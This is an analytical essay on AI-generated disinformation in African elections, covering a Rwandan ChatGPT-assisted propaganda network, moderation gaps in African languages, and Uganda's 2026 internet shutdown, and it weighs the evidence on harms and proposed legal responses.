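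Faking a crowd deceives people in a different way from faking a speech. A fact-checker could test the Trump video by checking whether he said those words. A post thanking Kagame for new roads may contain nothing false, but the campaign misleads readers by making it look as if hundreds of citizens wrote such posts independently. Investigators can't detect this from a single post, so they have to compare timing, wording and hashtags across thousands, which requires bulk data that platforms increasingly withhold.

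A fake speech works only if people watch it and believe it, but fake accounts can push a hashtag into the trending list or bury criticism even if hardly anyone reads a particular post. When journalists published an investigation into the death of the Rwandan reporter John Williams Ntwali, the network flooded discussion of it with praise for the government and posts about the football clubs the government sponsors.

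OpenAI followed up Clemson's findings and banned the ChatGPT accounts involved, which it linked to individuals in Rwanda. It did not say whether they worked for the government. The posts it found had single-digit replies, likes or shares at most, and many had none. The network's hashtags sometimes reached the top ten trends in Rwanda, though other people were using them too.

The campaign is very unlikely to have decided the election. Kagame had won over 98 per cent of the vote in 2017, and the authorities had kept serious opponents off the ballot. Wack thought supporters would use the posts as evidence of Kagame's popularity. The campaign continued after it was exposed. According to Forbidden Stories' *The Kagame regime has maintained its disinformation habit*, one of the accounts Clemson had identified later attacked South Africa's president with images made by Grok, X's AI system.

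### Why automated moderation fails in African languages

Nanfuka reports that automated moderation often fails because it lacks context and misses local nuance. These systems learn from posts that people have labelled as acceptable or harmful. Many African languages have very few labelled examples, compared with millions in English, so a system has little chance to learn that a harmless-looking word is a slur in one region or that an outrageous sentence is a joke. Campaigners in Kenya exploited this weakness in 2022 by using coded local terms.

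According to CIPESA, platforms failed to detect genocidal posts in Ethiopian languages during the Tigray war, partly because Facebook's Nairobi hub had too few moderators who spoke Tigrinya and Amharic. In Kenya, automated systems took down legitimate political posts and satire. Making filters stricter will catch more genocidal posts but also wrongly remove more legitimate ones.

Detection of propaganda also lags behind its production. The Rwandan network was using ChatGPT to write posts in Kinyarwanda in 2024, but the first digital tool for identifying propaganda in that language appeared only in July 2026, according to Dartmouth's *Working to Combat Propaganda in Overlooked Languages* (2026). The tool, built by the student Fabrice Niyigaba, may also be the first for any Bantu language. About 350 million people speak Bantu languages.

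Better language tools would not have solved the Rwandan case, though, because the network's behaviour exposed it rather than the content of its posts. Most of the posts that OpenAI found were in English, and praising a president does not break any rules.

### Does it change votes?

Nanfuka's "critical threat" could mean that AI fakes exist, that they spread widely, or that they change votes and trust. The cases clearly show that they exist. The evidence that they spread widely is mixed, and there is almost no evidence that they change votes.

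Allen and Nehring's review is the best check on Nanfuka's claim because it covers more than 100 cases from Africa and Europe, though it relies on existing evidence and adds no new data on social media. They write that knowledge of the effects of AI disinformation "remains scarce", but also that observers underestimated its impact in many African countries in 2024. These statements are hard to reconcile, because it is difficult to show that an impact was underestimated when few people have studied it. Allen and Nehring are more cautious than Nanfuka about how widely deepfakes spread. According to Gerhäusser and Schwikowski, they found that deepfakes circulate comparatively little in many African countries, where internet access is expensive or missing.

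According to its grant announcement, CIPESA funded Thraets, a civic technology group, to research the risks that AI disinformation posed to elections, with a focus on Ghana and Tunisia. The results in CIPESA's *Safeguarding African Democracies Against AI-Driven Disinformation* (2025) are mostly practical. Thraets built a quiz that teaches people to spot fakes and a public catalogue of AI-altered media. It trained ten Tunisian journalists in October 2024, the month of Tunisia's presidential election, and analysed more than 5,000 tweets about Kenya's protests. This work may help people resist AI fakes, but CIPESA mentions no findings about voters in Ghana or Tunisia, and the work doesn't show how much harm the fakes do.

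Ghana offers one suggestive case. Researchers found a network of bots on X that promoted the governing side before the December 2024 election. The bots got most of their likes and reposts from each other, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bot accounts on X allegedly promoting incumbent president's campaign ahead of elections*. The governing party lost. It might have lost by more without the bots, but accounts that mainly reach each other are unlikely to win many votes.

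CIPESA also cites the World Economic Forum, which named AI-generated misinformation and disinformation as a top global risk in 2024. The ranking comes from a survey of experts' fears, so it is not evidence of actual harm. Late that year, the Munich Security Conference concluded that AI content did not appear to have significantly affected election campaigns or outcomes so far.

Researchers could measure a fake's effect by showing it to some voters and not to others, then comparing their views. They would also need to know how many people saw it during the campaign. No one appears to have done both in any of the four countries. Even for propaganda in general, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) write in *Generative propaganda* that laboratory experiments support the concern in principle, but that AI's usefulness to real campaigns has been hard to establish.

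The effect of fakes on trust is harder still to measure, because fakes may erode trust in an election commission, but people who already distrust it may also be readier to believe fakes about it. Finlay and colleagues asked media students in their four countries about false claims. Students in Senegal trusted their electoral body more and seemed less inclined to believe disinformation. The students were not typical voters, and Finlay and colleagues call the link tentative.

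So Nanfuka's "critical threat" is best read as a warning, and a reasonable one, because the fakes of 2024 are a poor guide to later ones. In The Citizen's *Beware of deepfake*, fact-checkers examined a video of Zandile Dabula, the leader of a South African anti-migrant group, in which she seemed to say her parents were Zimbabwean. They thought someone had made it with Google's Veo 3, which can turn one photograph into a convincing clip with matching sound. Few viewers could have dismissed it as easily as they dismissed Trump's endorsement.

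### Deepfakes against women in politics

Women in politics face gendered disinformation. The fake claiming that Nandi-Ndaitwah had collapsed was one example, and CIVICUS (2025) puts the fakes that questioned her fitness for office in this category. In Rwanda, someone put the face of the would-be presidential candidate Victoria Ingabire on the body of a militia fighter with a machine gun.

The Tanda Community Network asked the people affected, surveying more than 100 women in Ghana, Senegal and Namibia and holding interviews and group discussions. In *Digital Shadows*, Arose, who works for the network, reports lasting psychological, social and professional harm from deepfake attacks and says that many victims stay silent for fear of stigma. A survey of this size can't show how common the attacks are. But a deepfake can cause this harm without persuading any voters, and if it drives a woman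 out of politics, it changes which candidates voters can choose from.

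## Uganda's 2026 shutdown and responses that protect rights

Uganda's government cut off public internet access two days before the January 2026 election, partly, it said, to curb misinformation. Nanfuka's two articles on the election are about internet access and don't mention AI, but they are relevant here because they examine a drastic response to the problem she describes elsewhere.

### From blocking social media to cutting off the country

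Nanfuka sees Uganda's internet restrictions escalating over three elections. In 2016 the authorities mainly blocked social media, for four days around the vote and again at Museveni's inauguration. In 2021 they blocked social media first and then shut down the whole internet, disrupting communication for five days. In 2026 they went straight to a full shutdown before voting began.

Nanfuka writes that after Meta removed the pro-government network in January 2021, the government "retaliated" by blocking the internet for five days and Meta's services indefinitely. The president's comments support her explanation of the Facebook block. He apologised to Facebook users but said "we cannot tolerate this arrogance", according to Techweez (2026). The motive for the wider shutdown is less clear. ISS Today reports a widespread view that the aim was to curb the influence of Bobi Wine, whose popularity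 among young people depended on social media.

The 2026 events began on 2 January, when Aminah Zawedde, permanent secretary at the ICT ministry, warned that people were already using AI to make deepfakes of candidates, imitate leaders' voices and run automated accounts that spread false stories. Some were also presenting manipulated figures as official results, she said, according to Xinhua's *Zawedde warns against misuse of AI ahead of general elections*. She proposed mild remedies, asking people to check claims before sharing them and telling the media to fact-check, and said existing law covered election offences. "Verification is not censorship; it is responsibility," she said, according to Nile Post's *ICT Permanent Secretary Warns AI Misuse Could Undermine Elections*.

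Zawedde and Nyombi Thembo, head of the Uganda Communications Commission (UCC), meanwhile called rumours of an internet shutdown "false and misleading". Many Ugandans doubted the officials, especially after a regulatory directive forced Starlink to stop operating in the country. Starlink had no local licence, so the regulator had an ordinary reason to act, but critics thought the government was closing off a satellite service that can work when ground networks go down.

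*Opposition Fears Digital Blackout As Uganda Tightens Grip On Internet* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that on 13 January Thembo called a notice of an indefinite internet and mobile money suspension "fake news". The notice may well have been a forgery, but the UCC's real order took effect at 6 p.m. the same day. *Uganda shuts down internet ahead of polls Thursday* (Njaaga, 2026) reports that companies had to suspend public internet access, stop selling and registering SIM cards, and block data roaming to some other countries. Hospital systems, core banking, utilities and the Electoral Commission's secure portals were supposed to stay connected.

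Ugandans voted on 15 January. Official results gave Museveni 71.65 per cent and Bobi Wine 24 per cent. Partial internet access returned late on 17 January, a few hours after the results were announced, according to allAfrica's *Why It Is Hard to Avoid the Internet in the World Today*. Measurements in OONI's *Uganda blocked social media following 2026 general election* (2026) show that people still could not use WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram or X normally. Nanfuka writes of "nearly five days" offline, but the Internet Society (2026) gives four days and five hours, which fits her own dates better.

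### What the shutdown cost

Nanfuka's most concrete example of harm to voters is the voting-day failure of biometric kits meant to verify their identity. The state had spent at least 53.8 billion shillings (15.1 million dollars) on the kits. The failures caused delays, and the fallback was to check voters by hand. The Electoral Commission's spokesperson acknowledged that some functions, including verification, needed the internet. It is therefore plausible that the shutdown caused the failures, but Nanfuka does not show that it did, and the commission's secure portals should have stayed online. The shutdown did make the failures harder to manage. Editors told ISS Today that they could not use their digital platforms to tell voters what was happening.

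Journalists already faced restrictions before the shutdown. Nation Media Group's Ugandan reporters had been unable to cover Museveni's campaign since March 2025 and parliament since that October. Once the internet went down, radio stations could still broadcast, but their reporters had trouble gathering news and cross-checking results. Shutdowns also hamper election monitors, who can normally send colleagues a photograph of a polling station's results sheet within seconds to compare with the official total. Nanfuka argues more generally that shutdowns undermine transparency and accountability. Human Rights Watch's *Uganda* (2026) likewise warned that blanket shutdowns threaten election integrity.

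The economic costs reached people with no interest in politics. Market vendors, freelancers and boda boda (motorcycle taxi) riders lost business or had to go back to cash, which left them less secure. Ride-hailing stopped, and people could not withdraw mobile money. The state lost revenue too, because the deadline for monthly tax returns fell on election day. Nanfuka gives no total for 2026 and notes that financial firms were reluctant to discuss their losses. ISOC Uganda, the Internet Society's local chapter, cites an estimate of 390 billion shillings (about 110 million dollars) for the 2021 shutdown.

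A government can rig a count with every network running, so Nanfuka goes too far in her first article when she argues that the election's credibility depends on whether the state leaves the internet on, and not on how the voting goes. A study she later worked on also complicates the link between internet access and democracy. House of Seshat, an African research institute, analysed more than 1.1 million social media posts around the election and found that nearly half the political activity on X consisted of retweets. She told Musoke (2026), in *Memes, shutdowns and Museveni's seventh term*, that growing internet use "has not translated into meaningful democratic participation". Her stronger argument is that voters, reporters and observers need the internet to check what officials tell them.

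### Was it necessary and proportionate?

In her second article, Nanfuka questions whether shutdowns are "necessary or proportionate", which are two legal tests. Under international human rights law, a government may restrict expression only if a law allows it and the restriction serves a legitimate aim, such as preventing violence. The restriction must also be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would achieve the aim, and proportionate, meaning that its harm doesn't outweigh its benefit. Removing a forged set of election results could pass both tests. Cutting off a whole country because someone might post forged results is much harder to justify.

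The government's stated aims were legitimate. According to CIO Africa, the UCC said it was acting on a "strong recommendation" from the Inter-Agency Security Committee and that it wanted to slow disinformation, reduce the risk of fraud and prevent incitement to violence. A false result or a fake video of a killing could start a riot on election night before anyone corrected it. Officials can't delete posts from foreign platforms themselves, and African governments often complain that Meta responds slowly to their requests. The exemptions for hospitals and banks also show some effort to limit the harm.

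The shutdown order silenced people who might have corrected false claims along with those making them. According to ISS Today, the Electoral Commission issued its own warnings about fake content days after the results. The government had milder options, such as publishing results from each polling station quickly, correcting rumours on radio and prosecuting people who incited violence. To pass the necessity test, it would have to show why these would have failed. CIPESA says outright that the shutdown was disproportionate, in a statement published separately from Nanfuka's article.

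The shutdown may also have been illegal under Ugandan law. The Uganda Law Society says the UCC can order a block only after a state of emergency has been formally declared, and none had been. Nanfuka made the same point to ISS Today but doubted that the law would restrain a government in which the president's son commands the army. Human rights lawyers sued the UCC and telecoms companies, including MTN and Airtel, in the High Court in Kampala.

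They could point to rulings elsewhere. CIPESA's *Mozambique's Internet Shutdown Case* (2026) describes several:

- In 2019 Zimbabwe's High Court ruled that the state security minister had no authority to order a shutdown.
- The court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, found that Togo's shutdown during protests in 2017 violated freedom of expression because no national law authorised it.
- In July 2026 Mozambique's Constitutional Council struck down 18 provisions of a telecommunications decree, some of which allowed the authorities to suspend services. It held that only parliament could create such powers.

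None of these rulings binds Uganda. A court win based only on the lack of a law authorising shutdowns might not last, because a parliament loyal to the president could pass one, so necessity and proportionality still matter. CIPESA notes that the ECOWAS court made clear, in a case about Guinea's 2020 restrictions, that a legal basis is not enough.

### What AI content circulated, and who made it

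The best account of manipulation during the election comes from a study commissioned by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The researchers used data, open-source investigations and fieldwork in Uganda. Karen Allen previewed their findings for the Institute for Security Studies in *Uganda's Digital Duel Reveals the Latest Election Manipulation Tactics* (2026).

Both the ruling party and Bobi Wine's party used "buzzers", fake profiles that people run by hand, often for pay. The clearest example involving AI was on the government's side. State-aligned influencers took over a popular entertainment channel on YouTube, streamed pro-government rallies and recut the footage as election explainers. They then passed the explainers to influencers on the ruling party's payroll, who shared them as if they were neutral reporting. A network of influencers promoted this material,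 which included deepfakes and videos taken out of context, under the name "The Longest Online Rally".

Foreign accounts were also active, some aligned with Russia and others with Donald Trump's MAGA movement. Some of these actors or their proxies used election hashtags to spread AI-generated images, often about foreign wars, but the researchers thought they played a marginal role. Women who stood for office faced more personal deepfakes and AI-generated images, according to Global Voices' *Women politicians face tech-facilitated violence in Uganda’s 2026 elections* (2026).

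Allen does not say how many AI-made items there were or how many people saw them. Her account shows that deepfakes were part of an organised campaign, but not that they were a large part.

A shutdown could keep most Ugandans from forwarding new deepfakes on polling day, but much of the false content was already out. A week before the vote, Gore (2026) reported in *How AI-Driven Misinformation Threatens Uganda’s 2026 Elections* that altered images and manipulated videos had circulated since early in the campaign. State-aligned influencers were behind some of the deception, so the government could have reduced it by reining in its own supporters. Instead, it shut down the internet while the state broadcaster stayed on air.

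Unverified claims still spread during the shutdown, including reports that Bobi Wine had been kidnapped. Reporters confirmed that police had gone to his home but could not substantiate a kidnapping. ISS Today reports that AI-made footage that seemed to show a helicopter above the house circulated despite the shutdown. A single fake can do more damage when journalists can't easily investigate it. Old and unverifiable videos were still surfacing more than a week after the vote.

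In an interview about the House of Seshat study, Nanfuka told Musoke that Grok, X's AI assistant, wrote more than 2,000 posts in the weeks after the vote, more than any human account in Uganda's political discussion on the platform. Gilbert Beyamba, a co-founder of House of Seshat, said users sometimes trusted and shared AI answers that contained errors. A shutdown only postpones this problem, because people have many questions when they reconnect after four days offline.

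### Recommendations from 2023, 2024 and 2025

CIPESA and its partners have made three sets of proposals that Nanfuka either co-wrote or reported.

The earliest dates from October 2023, when CIPESA, Global Partners Digital, ARTICLE 19 Senegal/West Africa, PROTEGE QV of Cameroon and the University of Pretoria's Centre for Human Rights submitted joint recommendations for a session of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. Nanfuka mentions the submission in her pre-2024 article, and CIPESA published the text. It asks for action from several groups:

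- **States** should narrow vague disinformation laws, replace criminal penalties for defamation and sedition with civil ones, and stop using shutdowns against disinformation. They should also publish reliable information themselves, support fact-checkers and media literacy, and train police to respect free expression.
- **Civil society groups** should document wrongful detentions and campaign for legal reform.
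- **The African Commission and other regional and international bodies** should issue clear guidance on disinformation laws and denounce their political use. The recommendations also ask the Commission's experts to visit countries that use these laws to restrict speech.

In the 2024 four-country study, Nanfuka and her three co-authors call for laws that balance free expression with measures against disinformation. They also want better media literacy, more transparency from platforms, training, and channels for the public to report false content, such as South Africa's Real411.

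CIPESA's 2025 proposals concern AI in general, not only elections. In *2025 State of Internet Freedom In Africa Report Documents the Implications* (2025), Nanfuka reports that none of the 14 countries studied had a law specifically on AI. CIPESA recommends that they pass one, set up AI and data governance bodies with real powers, and make human rights impact assessments mandatory. Before using an AI system, a government would have to assess whose rights it might harm and how to prevent that harm. For example, an assessment of an automated filter for election posts should measure how often the filter removes legitimate posts in Luganda.

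In March 2025 the African Commission instructed its special rapporteur on freedom of expression to develop guidelines for holding technology companies accountable for information integrity, according to Ainembabazi. The guidelines would address only part of the 2023 recommendations, most of which concern what states do.

### Asking governments for new laws

Several of these proposals depend on governments that Nanfuka distrusts. She describes governments as leading instigators of disinformation and says they use vague laws against it to curtail media freedom. Yet the documents from 2024 and 2025 call for the same governments to legislate. Zawedde, who dismissed talk of a shutdown in Uganda shortly before it happened, chairs the country's National AI Taskforce.

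The best evidence on how governments use such laws comes from LEXOTA, an online tracker of laws and government action against disinformation across sub-Saharan Africa. CIPESA runs it with its four partners in the 2023 submission. In a policy brief based on the tracker, Global Partners Digital (2023) counted nearly 90 laws that restrict disinformation, only two of which dealt specifically with it. The rest included 29 penal codes, 14 cybersecurity or cybercrime laws and 12 press laws, so police usually have an older law available.

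A companion brief, Global Partners Digital's *Impacts of their enforcement on freedom of expression* (2023), examines 80 cases in which authorities took action. The targets were journalists or media organisations in 38 cases, activists in 15 and political opponents in seven. The brief says that nearly 75 per cent of the cases had "questionable aims". Those three groups account for 60 cases, exactly 75 per cent, so the figure may reflect who was targeted more than a separate assessment of each case. The partners also collected the cases they could find, and abusive ones attract more attention from human rights groups, so the figure is not a reliable estimate of how much enforcement is abusive overall. Even so, 60 cases against critics and reporters are a serious problem.

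Nanfuka gives the example of Olamilekan Hammed, a Nigerian journalist. His website, EaglesForeSight, republished a report about the "alleged criminal records" of Dapo Abiodun, the governor of Ogun State, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Nigerian journalist detained after republishing article about Ogun state governor* (2022). Nigeria's domestic intelligence agency arrested him on 13 May 2022. He spent 138 days in detention before a federal court struck out the case on 27 September, according to Media Rights Agenda. The governor's spokesman denied that Abiodun was involved in the arrest, Olayinka reports in *Abiodun distances self from detention of blogger*.

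Nanfuka presents Hammed's case as a misuse of disinformation-related legislation. But the agency accused him of defamation and cybercrime, and of taking opposition money to smear the governor, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Court Keeps Journalists in Prison for 4 Months with Stringent Bail Conditions*. A carefully written disinformation law would not have protected him while he could still be accused of those other offences. His case supports the 2023 proposal to end criminal defamation more than it supports any new law.

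Supporters of legislation can reply that narrow drafting and independent oversight limit abuse. A law might punish only people who knowingly spread a falsehood to cause serious harm, and require a judge's approval before an arrest. Two rulings covered in CIPESA's *Cybercrime Laws False News Offences and Online Expression in Africa* (2026) show that wording matters. In 2026 Uganda's Constitutional Court struck down offences such as communication that "ridicules" or "demeans" because they were too vague. Kenya's Court of Appeal struck down provisions against false publications, partly because they could apply to people who share an error innocently.

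The reply is weakest at the moment of arrest. A strict definition of the offence helps a defendant at trial, but many people never get that far. In 2024 Nigeria narrowed its cybercrime law to require proof of intent to cause harm, much as reformers wanted. But CIPESA reports that in late 2025 authorities arrested another reporter on allegations of cyberbullying and criminal defamation, and detained two people in Kano over Facebook posts criticising public works. In nine of the LEXOTA cases, the authorities held people for an average of eight days and released them without charge, which may be enough if the aim is to frighten a critic.

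Oversight is also hard to secure. Uganda's communications regulator issued the shutdown order, so it is poorly placed to supervise new rules on election speech. The country's data protection office cannot impose fines, according to a joint report by CIPESA and two other groups described in *Uganda takes two steps forward, five steps back on digital rights* (Kisakye, 2026). Courts have been more independent, but they are slow. The offences that judges struck down in 2026 had been in force since 2022, and during that time authorities arrested people for insulting the president online.

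Bad laws may also spread to other countries. Schumann (2025) studied internet regulation in 44 sub-Saharan states from 2000 to 2022 and found that governments were more likely to adopt restrictive rules when such rules were common in their region. Unrest did not predict new restrictions. A country that passes a vague AI law in the name of election integrity could therefore give its neighbours a model.

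The proposals are safest where they limit what governments can do or require companies to disclose information. Repealing criminal defamation laws stops the police from using them against people. Mandatory impact assessments and access-to-information laws put duties on officials. Requiring platforms to publish who paid for each political advertisement would help expose a government's own campaigns, if the public can see the records, not only a regulator. New offences for ordinary people who post false or AI-made content are the riskiest option where the police answer to the ruling party. Even a law aimed only at coordinated networks could be enforced selectively in Uganda, where both main parties ran fake accounts in 2026 but only one controlled the police.
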